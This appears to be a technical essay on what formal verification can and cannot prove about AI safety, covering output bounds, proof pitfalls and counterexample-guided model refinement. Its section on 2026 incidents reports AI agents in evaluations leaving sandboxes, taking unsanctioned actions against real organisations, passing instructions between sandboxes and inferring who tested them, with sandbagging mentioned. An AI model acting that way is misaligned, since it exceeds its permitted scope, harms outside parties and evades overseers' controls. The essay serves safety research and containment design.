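Longer responses make this much harder. The test responses had at most 32 tokens. If each token has probability 0.9, a particular 32-token response has a probability of about 3 per cent, and a particular 1,000-token response about 2 in 10⁴⁶. Each long response is so improbable that the search would have to cover an enormous number of them. For reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and calculated bounds only for the answer that followed.

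Each bound applies to one set of weights, one prompt and one way of sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues extend the bounds to a collection of prompts by drawing prompts at random, which makes that part of the result statistical. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the prompts in their privacy task are risky for every model. Like any limit from random sampling, this one does not cover prompts from outside the collection, such as a new one written by an attacker.

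### The scale of neural-network verification

Researchers in a larger field try to prove properties of neural networks for whole ranges of inputs at once, usually in the form "for every input in this set, the output is in that set". For example, an analyst may want to prove that no small change to the pixels of a photograph changes the label an image classifier gives it.

Most verifiers calculate bounds layer by layer. For example, a tiny network might compute y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, and an analyst might want to prove that y is at most 1.5. Each term is between 0 and 1, so the first upper bound on y is 2, an over-approximation that is too high to prove the claim. The verifier can then split the range at zero. In each half, one of the two terms is always 0, so y is at most 1, which completes the proof. A large network may need an enormous number of splits.

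Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the networks on which researchers compare their tools:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Correct turn advice for ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to every pixel |
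| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same class for a range of 30-number descriptions of a sentence |

The transformers are the networks on this list most similar to language models, but Llama 3.3 70B is more than 900,000 times as large. The sentence classifier uses a language model to turn each sentence into numbers, but the proof covers only the small network that processes those numbers. Verification also faces obstacles other than size. On a standard set of small photographs, one network specially trained for verification labelled 84 per cent of the images correctly. For only 66 per cent of the images could a leading tool prove that the label was correct and would stay the same if the image changed slightly.

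Verification tools may improve quickly. The one that finished second in 2026 was built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But a faster tool would still need a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and nobody can describe "requests for help with a weapon" as a range of pixel values or any similar numerical range.

### What a fixed-depth transformer can compute

Another way to bound a model is to determine what its architecture could compute with any weights. Such a bound would hold for every prompt and any amount of fine-tuning. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing their input through a fixed number of layers. A longer input increases the amount of computation they do in parallel, but not the number of layers they apply in sequence.

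Complexity theorists describe this limit with TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth whose size grows only polynomially with the input and whose gates can check whether enough of their inputs are on. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that such circuits can closely approximate any standard transformer of fixed depth that answers at once. Under standard but unproven assumptions, the transformer therefore cannot decide in general whether a path connects two points in a network.

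The limit largely disappears if the model can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by a long series of swaps and asks where the first one ended up. To answer at once, the model has to combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers. If it writes down the order after each swap, every step is easy, because it only has to apply one swap to the order it last wrote. In an experiment with problems of this kind, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) found that models without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20 per cent, no better than guessing among five answers.

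How much power chain of thought adds to a transformer depends on the number of steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an idealised transformer with polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, using the text they generate to record the machine's state and tape.

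Tools have the same effect with less effort. An agent that cannot find a path through a large network in one step can write and run a ten-line program that finds it.

The upper bound for transformers that use a chain of thought is too high to rule out most harms. It excludes tasks that are infeasible for any ordinary computer, such as breaking well-designed encryption by brute force, but hacking and weapons work rarely require such tasks. The tighter bound for transformers that answer at once is also of little use here, because it applies to methods that must work for inputs of every length. A recipe for a toxin is one text of fixed length, and a model that has memorised it can output it without solving any hard problem. These theorems also describe what a transformer could compute with some choice of weights, so an evaluator cannot use them to determine which of those abilities a particular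 model has learned.

### Why dangerous advice has no usable specification

Researchers do have an exact specification for chess models, because the rules determine which moves are legal in every position. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on records of games and found that none always answered a legal sequence of moves with a legal move. One model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 17 per cent of games when its opponent played the legal moves to which the model assigned the highest probability, and in 97 per cent when the opponent tried to provoke an illegal move. The rules made each failure indisputable, but a search that found no failures would not have proved that the model was always correct.

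No formal rules define dangerous advice the way the rules of chess define a legal move. A developer could supply a list of forbidden phrases, which a prover can check easily. Wadhwa and colleagues' privacy oracle, for example, is a list of 3,294 email addresses. But a model can paraphrase instructions for a weapon, translate them, or spread them over several answers that each look harmless. A classifier can recognise some of these variations, and BEAVER accepts a classifier as its oracle, but the proof is then about the classifier's verdicts. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so all their guarantees depend on the oracle.

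A better definition would call an answer dangerous if it makes someone substantially more likely to succeed in building a weapon. A prover cannot evaluate that definition, because the answer's effect depends on the reader's skill, materials and persistence. Even Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial left it unclear how much language models help novices. Persuasion has the same problem, since an argument that persuades one listener may not persuade another.

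Hacking is easier to specify, because a program can check whether an exploit worked against a particular target. But a proof that a model cannot break into critical systems would have to cover every target, including software that the developer has never seen and software not yet written. An engineer could instead prove that one important program has no memory errors for any AI to exploit. That is again a proof about the environment, and it would have to be repeated for every program that matters.

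For the model itself, developers can rely only on safeguards and on inability arguments based on tests. Formal methods can support some of the safeguards. A developer could prove, for example, that every answer passes through a filter before a user sees it, but not that the filter recognises every dangerous answer.

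## How a correct proof can mislead

A proof about an agent's environment can be valid in every line while the environment is unsafe. The proof establishes that a conclusion follows from an environment model and a specification, which is the formal statement of what must never happen. Whether the model and the specification are right is a separate question, and so is whether the running software behaves as the model describes. There are four common ways for a valid proof to give false comfort, and all four can occur in the file example:

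| Fault | How it could happen in the file example |
|---|---|
| Missing transition | A nightly job publishes the shared folder, and the model contains no such job |
| Wrong specification | The analyst proves that no outsider can open the confidential file, but a copy of its text is public |
| Unverified component | The proof covers the permission rules, but the program that carries them out has a bug |
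| Trivially true property | A typing error makes Copy's condition impossible to meet, so nothing in the model can ever leak |

### The nightly job

Suppose the company removes the Publish tool, relying on the earlier proof that the confidential text can't become public without it. But years ago an administrator set up a job that publishes whatever is in the shared folder at 2 a.m. One afternoon the agent reads the file, requests write access to the folder and copies the text there. The job publishes the text that night, without any further action by the agent.

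Like the missing tool, the job makes P true if F is true. Adding it to the model makes the dangerous state reachable again. The analyst's proof was correct, because Read, Request and Copy do leave P false, but the job was not on the list of things to check.

A containment layer that refuses every request to publish wouldn't help, because the agent never makes one. Tests might miss the leak as well. If each of the red team's 300 runs lasts ten minutes, takes place during office hours and starts from a fresh copy of the environment, no run includes 2 a.m. The tests and the proof would then agree, but their agreement would be very weak evidence of safety because both leave out what happens at 2 a.m.

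### A secret key and readable traffic

The best-known real case of a missing transition is in WPA2, the protocol that most Wi-Fi networks used for encryption in 2017. A device and a router first agree on a fresh key by exchanging four messages, known as the handshake. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), Changhua He, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens described an attack on the encryption that contradicted neither result.

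The formal models did not cover key installation, the step in which a device that has the key starts encrypting with it. Radio messages sometimes get lost, so a router may repeat part of the handshake. Many devices responded to the repeated message by installing the same key again, which reset a counter that is supposed to make the encryption of every packet different.

The arithmetic shows why a reset counter matters. The device encrypts a packet p by combining it with a stream k of random-looking bits, which it computes from the key and the counter. The result is c = p ⊕ k, where ⊕ flips each bit of p that lines up with a 1 in k. If two packets use the same counter value, they use the same stream, and

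c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

The stream cancels out. An eavesdropper who can guess one packet can then work out the other without ever learning the key.

The claim that the key stays secret was therefore true, but attackers could still read people's traffic. The model was missing a transition, and the specification was too narrow, since users care about the secrecy of their data and only indirectly about the key. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) have since proved the corrected protocol secure in a model that includes key installation and the counters.

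### Bugs around the verified code

In 2017, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Such systems keep data consistent across several servers, and their protocols are easy to get wrong. Their paper, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reports 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

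Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Verdi, for example, could lose data if a server crashed while replacing its saved snapshot. Three bugs were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and none were in the protocols. One of the tool bugs could let an incorrect program pass as verified.

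This is good evidence for verification as well as against it. The proofs seem to have eliminated the kind of bug they covered, which is common in unverified systems. The remaining bugs clustered around the proofs' assumptions, which makes them easier to find. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test those assumptions, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

A proof may also take computer arithmetic for granted. Many neural-network verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs it rounds every result. For example, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in the 32-bit format that neural networks often use. Representable numbers of that size are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸.

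Jia and Rinard (2021) used this difference to attack verified networks in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They adjusted images until a verifier could only just prove that no tiny change would alter the network's label. Then they searched within the range covered by the proof and found changes that did alter it. The proof applied to a network with exact arithmetic, but real computers round. The search relied on images very close to the boundary, so rounding probably matters much less where the margin is larger. But they also showed that someone can design a network to make a different type of verifier give wrong results, so a developer who checks a network from an untrusted supplier can't assume that rounding errors are random. The remedy is to over-approximate the rounding error, so that the proof covers every value the computer might produce.

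### Wrong and empty specifications

A sound model is of little use if the analyst proves the wrong property of it. Suppose the company's rule is that the agent may not publish anything without approval. One formal version requires that an approval has already happened whenever the agent publishes. Another requires only that an approval happens eventually, which lets the agent publish first and ask afterwards. A verifier can prove either version, and it does not detect that the second misstates the rule.

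Language models make specifications easy to produce, but they often differ in meaning from the original. In their review of safety research on agents, Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) had the right meaning. PDDL describes actions by their conditions and effects, much like the table of four file tools, so a bad translation can put errors in the environment model as well as the goal.

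The lower figure matches GPT-4o's result on Planetarium, a benchmark from 2024, and newer models may do much better. Worryingly, about 96 per cent of GPT-4o's translations were well-formed PDDL, so a tool that checked only the grammar would have accepted nearly all of them, including most of the wrong ones. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating and expect further studies to produce substantially different figures.

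Some proofs are correct but uninformative. If a typing error makes Copy require that R be both true and false, no sequence of actions can put the text in the folder, so "P is false" holds in every reachable state and would hold even if the company had no access control at all. The PocketFlow proof about an empty list of tool calls was of this kind. Agenra's search for useful outcomes is one way to detect such proofs.

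Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from a contradiction. If the folder starts empty in one line of the model and full in another, a prover can derive both "P is never true" and "P is always true". Analysts can look for this by trying to prove something plainly false. If the proof succeeds, they cannot trust any of the prover's other results about the model.

### Models accepted because they match a sample

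An analyst might check for missing transitions by comparing the model with recordings of the real environment. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studies how well this works for code world models, which are programs written by a language model to imitate an environment so that a planner can use them to choose actions. Developers accept such a program if it reproduces a sample of recorded behaviour.

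The danger is a rule that rarely applies but matters a great deal when it does. If the rule applies in a fraction r of test runs, N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N, the formula behind the rule of three. For the nightly job, r is zero if every recording comes from office hours, so the runs are certain to miss the rule for any N.

One of the three test environments is a cart on a track. A small reward lies to the left, and one more than three times as large lies to the right, behind a wall. Random driving hits the wall in 31.7 per cent of runs when the wall is close and in 0.24 per cent when it is far away. At the lower rate, there is a 49 per cent chance that none of 300 test runs will hit the wall.

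Aguilar Martín gave a planner a version of the program without the wall. The planner drove right and got stuck in every episode, losing nearly all the reward it could have earned. This happened wherever the wall was, even where random driving hardly ever reached it, because the wall stood between the planner and what it was trying to reach. By one calculation, only about 2 per cent of the planner's queries to the program fell in the region where the acceptance test was guaranteed to catch the error.

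The same reasoning applies to a dangerous state. An agent looking for a way out will visit the places where the model is wrong far more often than a random sample of ordinary behaviour does. A proof would not have caught the error either, because reachability analysis of the program without the wall would have correctly found that the cart in the program can reach the large reward.

In the cart and pendulum environments, the language models also never supplied the missing rule themselves when the sample contained no contact with the obstacle. The resulting programs always passed the test but misled the planner. When the sample contained contacts, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. But when the obstacle was a region on a plane instead of a point on a line, none of 156 attempts recovered it. In one version with especially informative data, the language model never found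 the region, although a three-line curve fit found it from every sample.

Drawing a fresh sample for the acceptance test lowers the chance of missing the rule. If the language model was given N runs and the test uses M new ones, the chance that all of them miss the rule is (1 − r)^(N+M), compared with (1 − r)^N if the test reuses the original N runs.

Smooth environments offer some further protection. Suppose that neither the real environment nor the model ever changes its output by more than L units per unit of input, and that the test ignores differences up to ε. If the two differ by η at one point, they must also differ by more than ε everywhere within a distance of

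(η − ε)/2L.

With η = 1, ε = 0.1 and L = 3, that distance is 0.15, so the error occupies a region that enough samples will hit. Software permissions are not smooth, because changing one bit can turn a refusal into an approval. An error in a model of them can therefore be confined to a single state.

Some errors are harmless. Aguilar Martín proves that a wrong rule that agrees with the truth on every reachable state will never conflict with a sample or mislead a planner. The evidence on the other errors comes from a single-author preprint on three small artificial environments, so the failure rates may not carry over to real systems. The formula for the probability of missing a rare rule does carry over, provided the runs are independent.

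### The boundaries that failed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations discovered that their test environments for AI agents were less isolated than they had believed. Effect exclusivity, the assumption that every outside effect passes through the modelled interface, failed in these incidents, although no formal proof did.

OpenAI says that Irregular, which runs evaluations for it, reported an incident on 29 July. The models had to find hidden information in a simulated environment and were told that they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the environment connected, and the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. The assumptions that the environment was closed and that the target did not exist were therefore both false, though either error would have been harmless without the other. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*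 (2026) reports that the model exploited the real site as if it were part of the exercise.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the incident involved a few of its customers and says Irregular has no evidence that any customer's systems were breached. According to SC Media, Irregular traced the disclosures to one fault in one evaluation scenario. When several laboratories rely on the same evaluator, a single mistake about a boundary can undermine all their results.

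Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations from third-party test environments. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed them to misconfiguration. The rate was about one in 47,000 runs, so a developer who inspected a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have found no cases. SC Media notes that two of the organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the activity either.

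SC Media rightly distinguishes these third-party cases from OpenAI's internal incident, in which agents left an isolated evaluation through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. In the third-party cases, the environment had a connection that nobody had listed, a missing transition that a network inventory would have found. In the internal case, OpenAI had knowingly permitted the route but assumed that the software guarding it was secure. That software was an unverified component, and an inventory would not have revealed its flaw.

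*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) examines what the incidents imply for sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run agents. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out that someone at OpenAI saw signs of unexpected activity in late May, but the company acted only in early July, when the traffic crashed a server. For more than a month, OpenAI had evidence that the assumption was false, but nobody drew that conclusion. By late September, OpenAI was pausing training again because an agent had reached an outside chatbot.

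Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Green's explanation that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. Green thinks email, Slack or shared documents could link people's personal agents in the same way, which would provide the ingredients of a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. Franco and Gershenson's result that agents which are safe separately may be unsafe in a group therefore applies to sandboxed agents that share a channel.

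### A sandbox that held

AISI's incident was different because its agents were meant to have internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave them access so that it could measure what a capable human attacker could do. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. AISI found no resulting harm.

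The sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's own systems, as intended, and no agent tried to break out or attack those systems. If AISI had proved beforehand that no agent could reach its internal network, the proof would have been correct but would have addressed the wrong danger.

Two other assumptions were false. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had also seen no clear need to tell models with alignment training to leave real people alone. Some prompts were misconfigured in a way that made the task look impossible within its permitted scope, which may have pushed agents to go outside it. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions. In the most serious case, a person stopped the agent by refusing to approve its code.

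AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". The havoc model rests on the same reasoning, which AISI reached from experience instead of theory. The institute announced finer network controls for its simulated networks, monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checks that each task is solvable by the intended route. Its evaluators must now justify internet access instead of having it by default. On 1 October, AISI (2026) published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained.

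Blocking an agent's actions does not limit what it can learn. In April, before these incidents, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. All of this could happen even with a correct proof that nothing leaves the sandbox, and an agent that knows who is testing it can sandbag more easily.

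Stricter boundaries also limit capability testing. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026) that Anthropic has temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, and monitors in real time the web-search tests that still need it. An agent without internet access can't download tools or look up a known flaw, so its score may further understate what an attacker could get the agent to do. Irregular has called for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during pre-deployment evaluations.

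SC Media also proposes that every evaluation leave a record of its configuration. If someone discovers three months later that a boundary was open, the developer can find out which results depended on that boundary. A formal proof needs the same kind of record, because a change to the environment can make one of its premises false even if the proof itself hasn't changed.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

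People disagree about how far these problems limit formal methods, and the dispute centers on the most ambitious plan for using them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out that plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. They hope to apply this framework to AI systems that act in the physical world and among people. The file example has the same three parts on a tiny scale.

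Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while the threats are physical. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Proving that an AI will not design a dangerous pathogen would require a model of what any given DNA sequence does in a human body. Even with perfect rules, the prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which may be impossible to collect. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing expert who worked at Anthropic, similarly objects that the framework moves the difficulty into the world model, and that anyone with a model good enough to predict the harms of a powerful AI would already have solved most of the problem.

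Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can err on the side of caution and express uncertainty as probabilities, and it has to cover only the setting in which people will use the AI. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, disputes Dickson's view of physics, since the laws that govern ordinary matter are well known. He also argues that engineers can design systems to make the proofs manageable. For instance, a DNA synthesiser could make only sequences signed by an approved authority, and engineers could prove that it checks signatures without modelling the human body.

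Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right that a proof inherits every error in its world model, and the WPA2 case shows that this can happen even with a small protocol that experts have studied closely. Their argument doesn't rule out useful guarantees, though. Moon and Varshney proved modest but real properties of an agent framework without modelling anything outside the software.

Ammann's reply is logically correct, since an over-approximation is enough for a proof of safety. But it is hard to find one that is both complete and precise enough to be useful. A cautious model of how a paragraph affects its reader would have to allow that it could persuade the reader to do something terrible, so the proof would fail for any AI that is allowed to write.

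A proof that bounds the probability of harm can also mislead. Suppose it limits that probability to one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important. The overall chance of harm could then be as high as about 1 per cent. Tightening the bound to one in ten million would barely change that figure, but cutting the chance of an omission to 0.5 per cent would roughly halve it.

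Omohundro's synthesiser shows that good design can replace a hard scientific question with an easier one about a machine. Somebody still has to decide which sequences are safe to sign, and the guarantee doesn't cover older synthesisers that lack the check. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't help with either problem, just as it would not have helped the file company's analyst learn about a job scheduled for 2 a.m.

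## Refining a formal model with red-team counterexamples

A formal model of an environment can raise false alarms and miss real routes, such as the nightly job. Engineers who verify hardware and software have a standard procedure for removing false alarms, and red-teamers can help find missing routes. The two methods are hard to combine because a red team's failure to carry out a route is easy to mistake for evidence that the route does not exist.

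### Removing false alarms automatically

When an analyst simplified the file model by dropping R, the model reported a leak that could not happen, and putting R back removed it. In a model with hundreds of facts, somebody has to work out which one to put back. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated this. Their method starts with a coarse model, each of whose states stands for a group of states of the detailed program. One coarse state can lead to another if any detailed state in the first group can lead to any in the second. The coarse model is therefore an over-approximation, and a proof that it is safe carries over to the program. The method then works as follows:

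1. Check the coarse model. If no path leads to the dangerous state, the program is safe.
2. If there is a path, replay it on the detailed program.
3. If the replay reaches the dangerous state, report the path as a real counterexample.
4. If the replay fails, the counterexample is spurious. Split the coarse state just before the point of failure so that the path disappears, and check the model again.

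The replay is a calculation, and nobody has to run the program. Let Cᵢ be the group of detailed states that the i-th coarse state on the path stands for. The calculation starts with S₀, the initial states in C₀, and continues with

Sᵢ = Post(Sᵢ₋₁) ∩ Cᵢ.

If some Sᵢ is empty, no run of the program can follow the path. The sets contain every matching detailed state, so one calculation covers every way of following the path.

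Suppose the company has an ordinary report as well as the confidential file. The agent may read the report, but the system refuses every request to read the confidential file. The other three tools work as in the original example. An analyst writes a coarse model with a fact A, "the agent has read a file", which does not record which file it was. The checker reports a four-step leak, and the analyst replays it:

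| Action | True in the coarse model | Where a real run could be |
|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | nothing read |
| Read | A | report read |
| Request write access | A, W | report read, access granted |
| Copy | A, W, F | nowhere |
| Publish | A, W, F, P | nowhere |

The replay fails at Copy. The coarse model lets Copy put the confidential text in the folder, because an agent that "has read a file" might have read the confidential one. In a real run, the agent has only the report to copy. The coarse state before Copy therefore groups the states that a run can reach, none of which leads to a leak, with unreachable states that would lead to one. The analyst separates them by adding R, which records whether the agent has read the confidential file. In the new model, no action makes R true, so F and P stay false in all four reachable states, which proves that the environment is safe.

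Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split that adds the fewest new states is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They therefore use a faster method that gives a good enough split. A finite program allows only finitely many splits, so the procedure always ends with a real counterexample or a proof. They tried it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor design with about 500 registers, which two other model checkers had failed to verify. After three rounds of refinement, their tool found a previously unknown bug.

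### What changes with an agent in an open environment

The method needs a complete formal description of the program to determine whether a counterexample is real. A company with an AI agent has no such description of its file system, its staff or the outside services they use, but people can run tests in the real environment. Information then has to pass both ways between the model and the tests.

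When the checker finds a path to the dangerous state, red-teamers try to carry it out. The path gives them an exact target, which an open-ended search for prompts lacks, and they can work on one step at a time. Suppose an agent takes each of four steps with probability 0.3. It completes all four in one run with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent, so the team would need about 370 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this happen. If the team can restart the environment from the state that the previous step produced, nine attempts at each step, or 36 in total, give a 96 per cent chance of seeing that step. Joining the successful steps together then shows that the path is feasible.

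A red team may also observe behaviour that the model does not allow. Suppose the company has removed Publish, and the red team leaves an agent running overnight and finds the confidential text public in the morning, although no action in the model can make P true. The analyst has to add a transition to the model and redo the proof, because the old proof did not cover that transition.

The added transition should usually be broader than the event in the log. Until someone finds the cause, it is safer to let the text become public from any state in which F is true, since the worst result of adding too much is another false alarm. If the agent had write access on the night of the leak, a transition that applies only when W is true would fit the log, but it would miss a leak that happens after the agent loses access, because the job publishes the folder either way.

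A run can reveal an error in the model even when nothing leaks. If an agent writes to the folder before anyone has granted access, the model is wrong about W, and the proof may depend on W. Evaluators should therefore compare every recorded step with the model, including steps from runs they would otherwise file as failed attacks.

Clarke and colleagues' procedure does not include this correction. It only removes behaviours from the coarse model, so a route missing from the detailed description stays missing.

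### Why a failed attempt does not remove a path

A red team can confirm that a proposed path is real by carrying it out, but a failed attempt does not rule the path out. Suppose the checker returns a path of reading, requesting access, copying and publishing in the original file environment, and the agent declines to copy the text in 200 attempts. Because of the elicitation gap, those failures do not show that the path is impossible.

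If an analyst deletes the Copy transition after those 200 failures, the next check will produce a proof of safety. The proof is worthless because it rests only on the red team's failure. Each such deletion shrinks the set of modelled behaviours towards the set evaluators have observed.

Red-teamers can avoid the elicitation problem by sending the tool calls themselves. A script does not refuse or sandbag, so its failure is better evidence than an AI model's failure that the environment blocks the route. But a script can still miss an open route, because one action in the formal model may stand for thousands of different calls. For example, "copy" might fail with the file's original name and work with a shortened one. A script can also miss an open route by chance. If a human reviewer grants 10 per cent of requests for access, the probability of twenty refusals in a row is 12 per cent.

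An analyst can therefore justify removing a path in only two ways. One is to prove that the path is infeasible. The other is to show that it fails in an exact replay on deterministic code, with the same starting state and the same calls, where nothing else can affect the result. If the path in the model stands for several sequences of calls, every one of them has to fail.

Some red-teaming platforms already have the features that an exact replay needs. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 50 simulated environments that imitate services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and evaluators can reset an environment to any saved state. But a replay that fails in the simulated PayPal rules out the route only in the simulation. The company would still need evidence that the real service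 behaves the same way.

Symbolic execution is one way to prove that an outcome is infeasible. It turns a program's code into a logical formula that covers all the runs under consideration, and a solver then determines whether any input in a chosen range produces a given result. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to investigate a simulated crash caused by a self-driving car. An investigator can ask whether the car might have stayed still if the other car had signalled differently. A "no" means no input in the range would have had that effect, which is a much stronger result than a series of failed trials. Judson and colleagues modelled their procedure on Clarke and colleagues' loop, but in theirs a person chooses each question and decides when to stop. The file company could ask a similar question about its permission code, such as whether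 any file name makes Copy put the confidential text in the folder.

### The loop in both directions

With these rules, the whole procedure looks like this, where M is the environment model and D the dangerous state:

```
M := a model with every behaviour the analyst can identify
unresolved := an empty list

repeat:
    run tests on the real system and record every step
    if a run reaches D:
        report a real leak and stop
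    if a recorded step is missing from M:
        add it to M, with any similar steps the same cause may allow
        start the next round

    look in M for a path to D that repeats no state
        and is not in the unresolved list
    if there is one:
        try it on the real system, by script and with the agent
        if the attempt reaches D:
            report a real leak and stop
        if exact replay on deterministic code fails
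                for every version of the path,
            or a proof shows that the path is infeasible:
            refine M to exclude the path
        otherwise:
            add the path to the unresolved list
    else if the unresolved list is not empty:
        report "not proved safe", with the list, and stop
    else if the test budget has run out:
        report "no path in M and no mismatch found", and stop
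```

The unresolved list includes every route that the red team could neither carry out nor rule out, so that no one mistakes a failed attack for proof that the route is impossible. This can make the list long, but the company can shorten it by changing the environment, even if it learns nothing more about the agent. For example, if it can't tell whether the agent could be induced to copy the text, it can remove write access, correct the formal model and start again.

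If the lists of facts and possible events are fixed and the environment does not change, the model can need only a limited number of corrections, because nobody will have to restore a transition that a proof has excluded or delete one that a test has observed. With 16 states and four tools there are 16 × 4 × 16 = 1,024 conceivable transitions, so there can be at most 1,024 corrections. An open environment has no such limit, because nobody can know in advance how many more facts the tests will reveal. To describe the nightly job, for example, the analyst has to add an event that no tool causes, and perhaps a fact about the time of day.

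### Black-box checking

*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) describes a loop that works in both directions for a simpler kind of system than an AI agent. The tester cannot see the system's internal structure, but knows all the possible inputs and an upper limit, n, on the number of states. The tester can also reset the system to its starting state and see whether it accepts each input. From any given state, an input can have only one result.

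The tester begins without a model. A learning algorithm sends sequences of inputs to the system and builds a small model that fits the responses. A model checker then looks for a sequence that makes the model violate the required property. If it finds one, the tester runs that sequence on the real system. The bug is proved real if the system does the same thing. Otherwise, the learning algorithm uses the difference to build a larger model. In this setting a failed attempt does refute the counterexample, because the system is deterministic and the tester can reset it. *Adaptive Model Checking* describes the same use of refuted counterexamples to make the model more accurate. Later researchers adapted the approach to start from an existing model that is only roughly right, which is closer to the position of a company that has already described its file system.

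If the checker finds no violation, the tester runs conformance tests, which compare the real system's behavior on chosen input sequences with the model's predictions. The tester returns any mismatch to the learning algorithm. If the model passes every test needed to rule out a different system with up to n states, the real system has the required property.

Most of the work is in this last stage. If the learned model has l states and there are p possible inputs, the number of tests grows as p^(n−l+1) times smaller factors, where n − l is the number of additional, hidden states the system might have. With four inputs, allowing for no hidden states gives a factor of 4. Allowing for five gives 4,096, ten gives about 4 million, and twenty gives about 4 trillion.

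Peled and colleagues prove that no testing strategy can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. They use a machine that works like a combination lock, with a chain of n states. In each state, one input moves it forward and every other input sends it back to the start. The fault appears only at the end of the chain, after the right n − 1 inputs in a row. A tester who skips even one sequence of that length cannot tell a faulty lock with that combination from a machine with no fault. With four inputs and 11 states, there are more than a million sequences to try.

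They regard such machines as pathological, and show that in almost all randomly generated machines an error would appear after a number of steps that grows only polynomially. This result is less reassuring in security, because a password check is a combination lock by design, and anyone who plants a hidden trigger in a program has good reason to make it work the same way.

The nightly job shows how much the method depends on knowing all the inputs. A tester who lists only the agent's tools will never find the job, whatever the value of n. If the tester includes "wait one hour" as an input, the job becomes a lock that opens after enough waits in a row and is easy to find.

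These assumptions suit the software around an agent much better than the agent itself. A language model usually samples its answers at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. If each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 counts as an input, allowing for one more hidden state also multiplies the number of tests by 100,000. The agent's tools, however, may have only a few kinds of input, and a script can test them without involving the AI.

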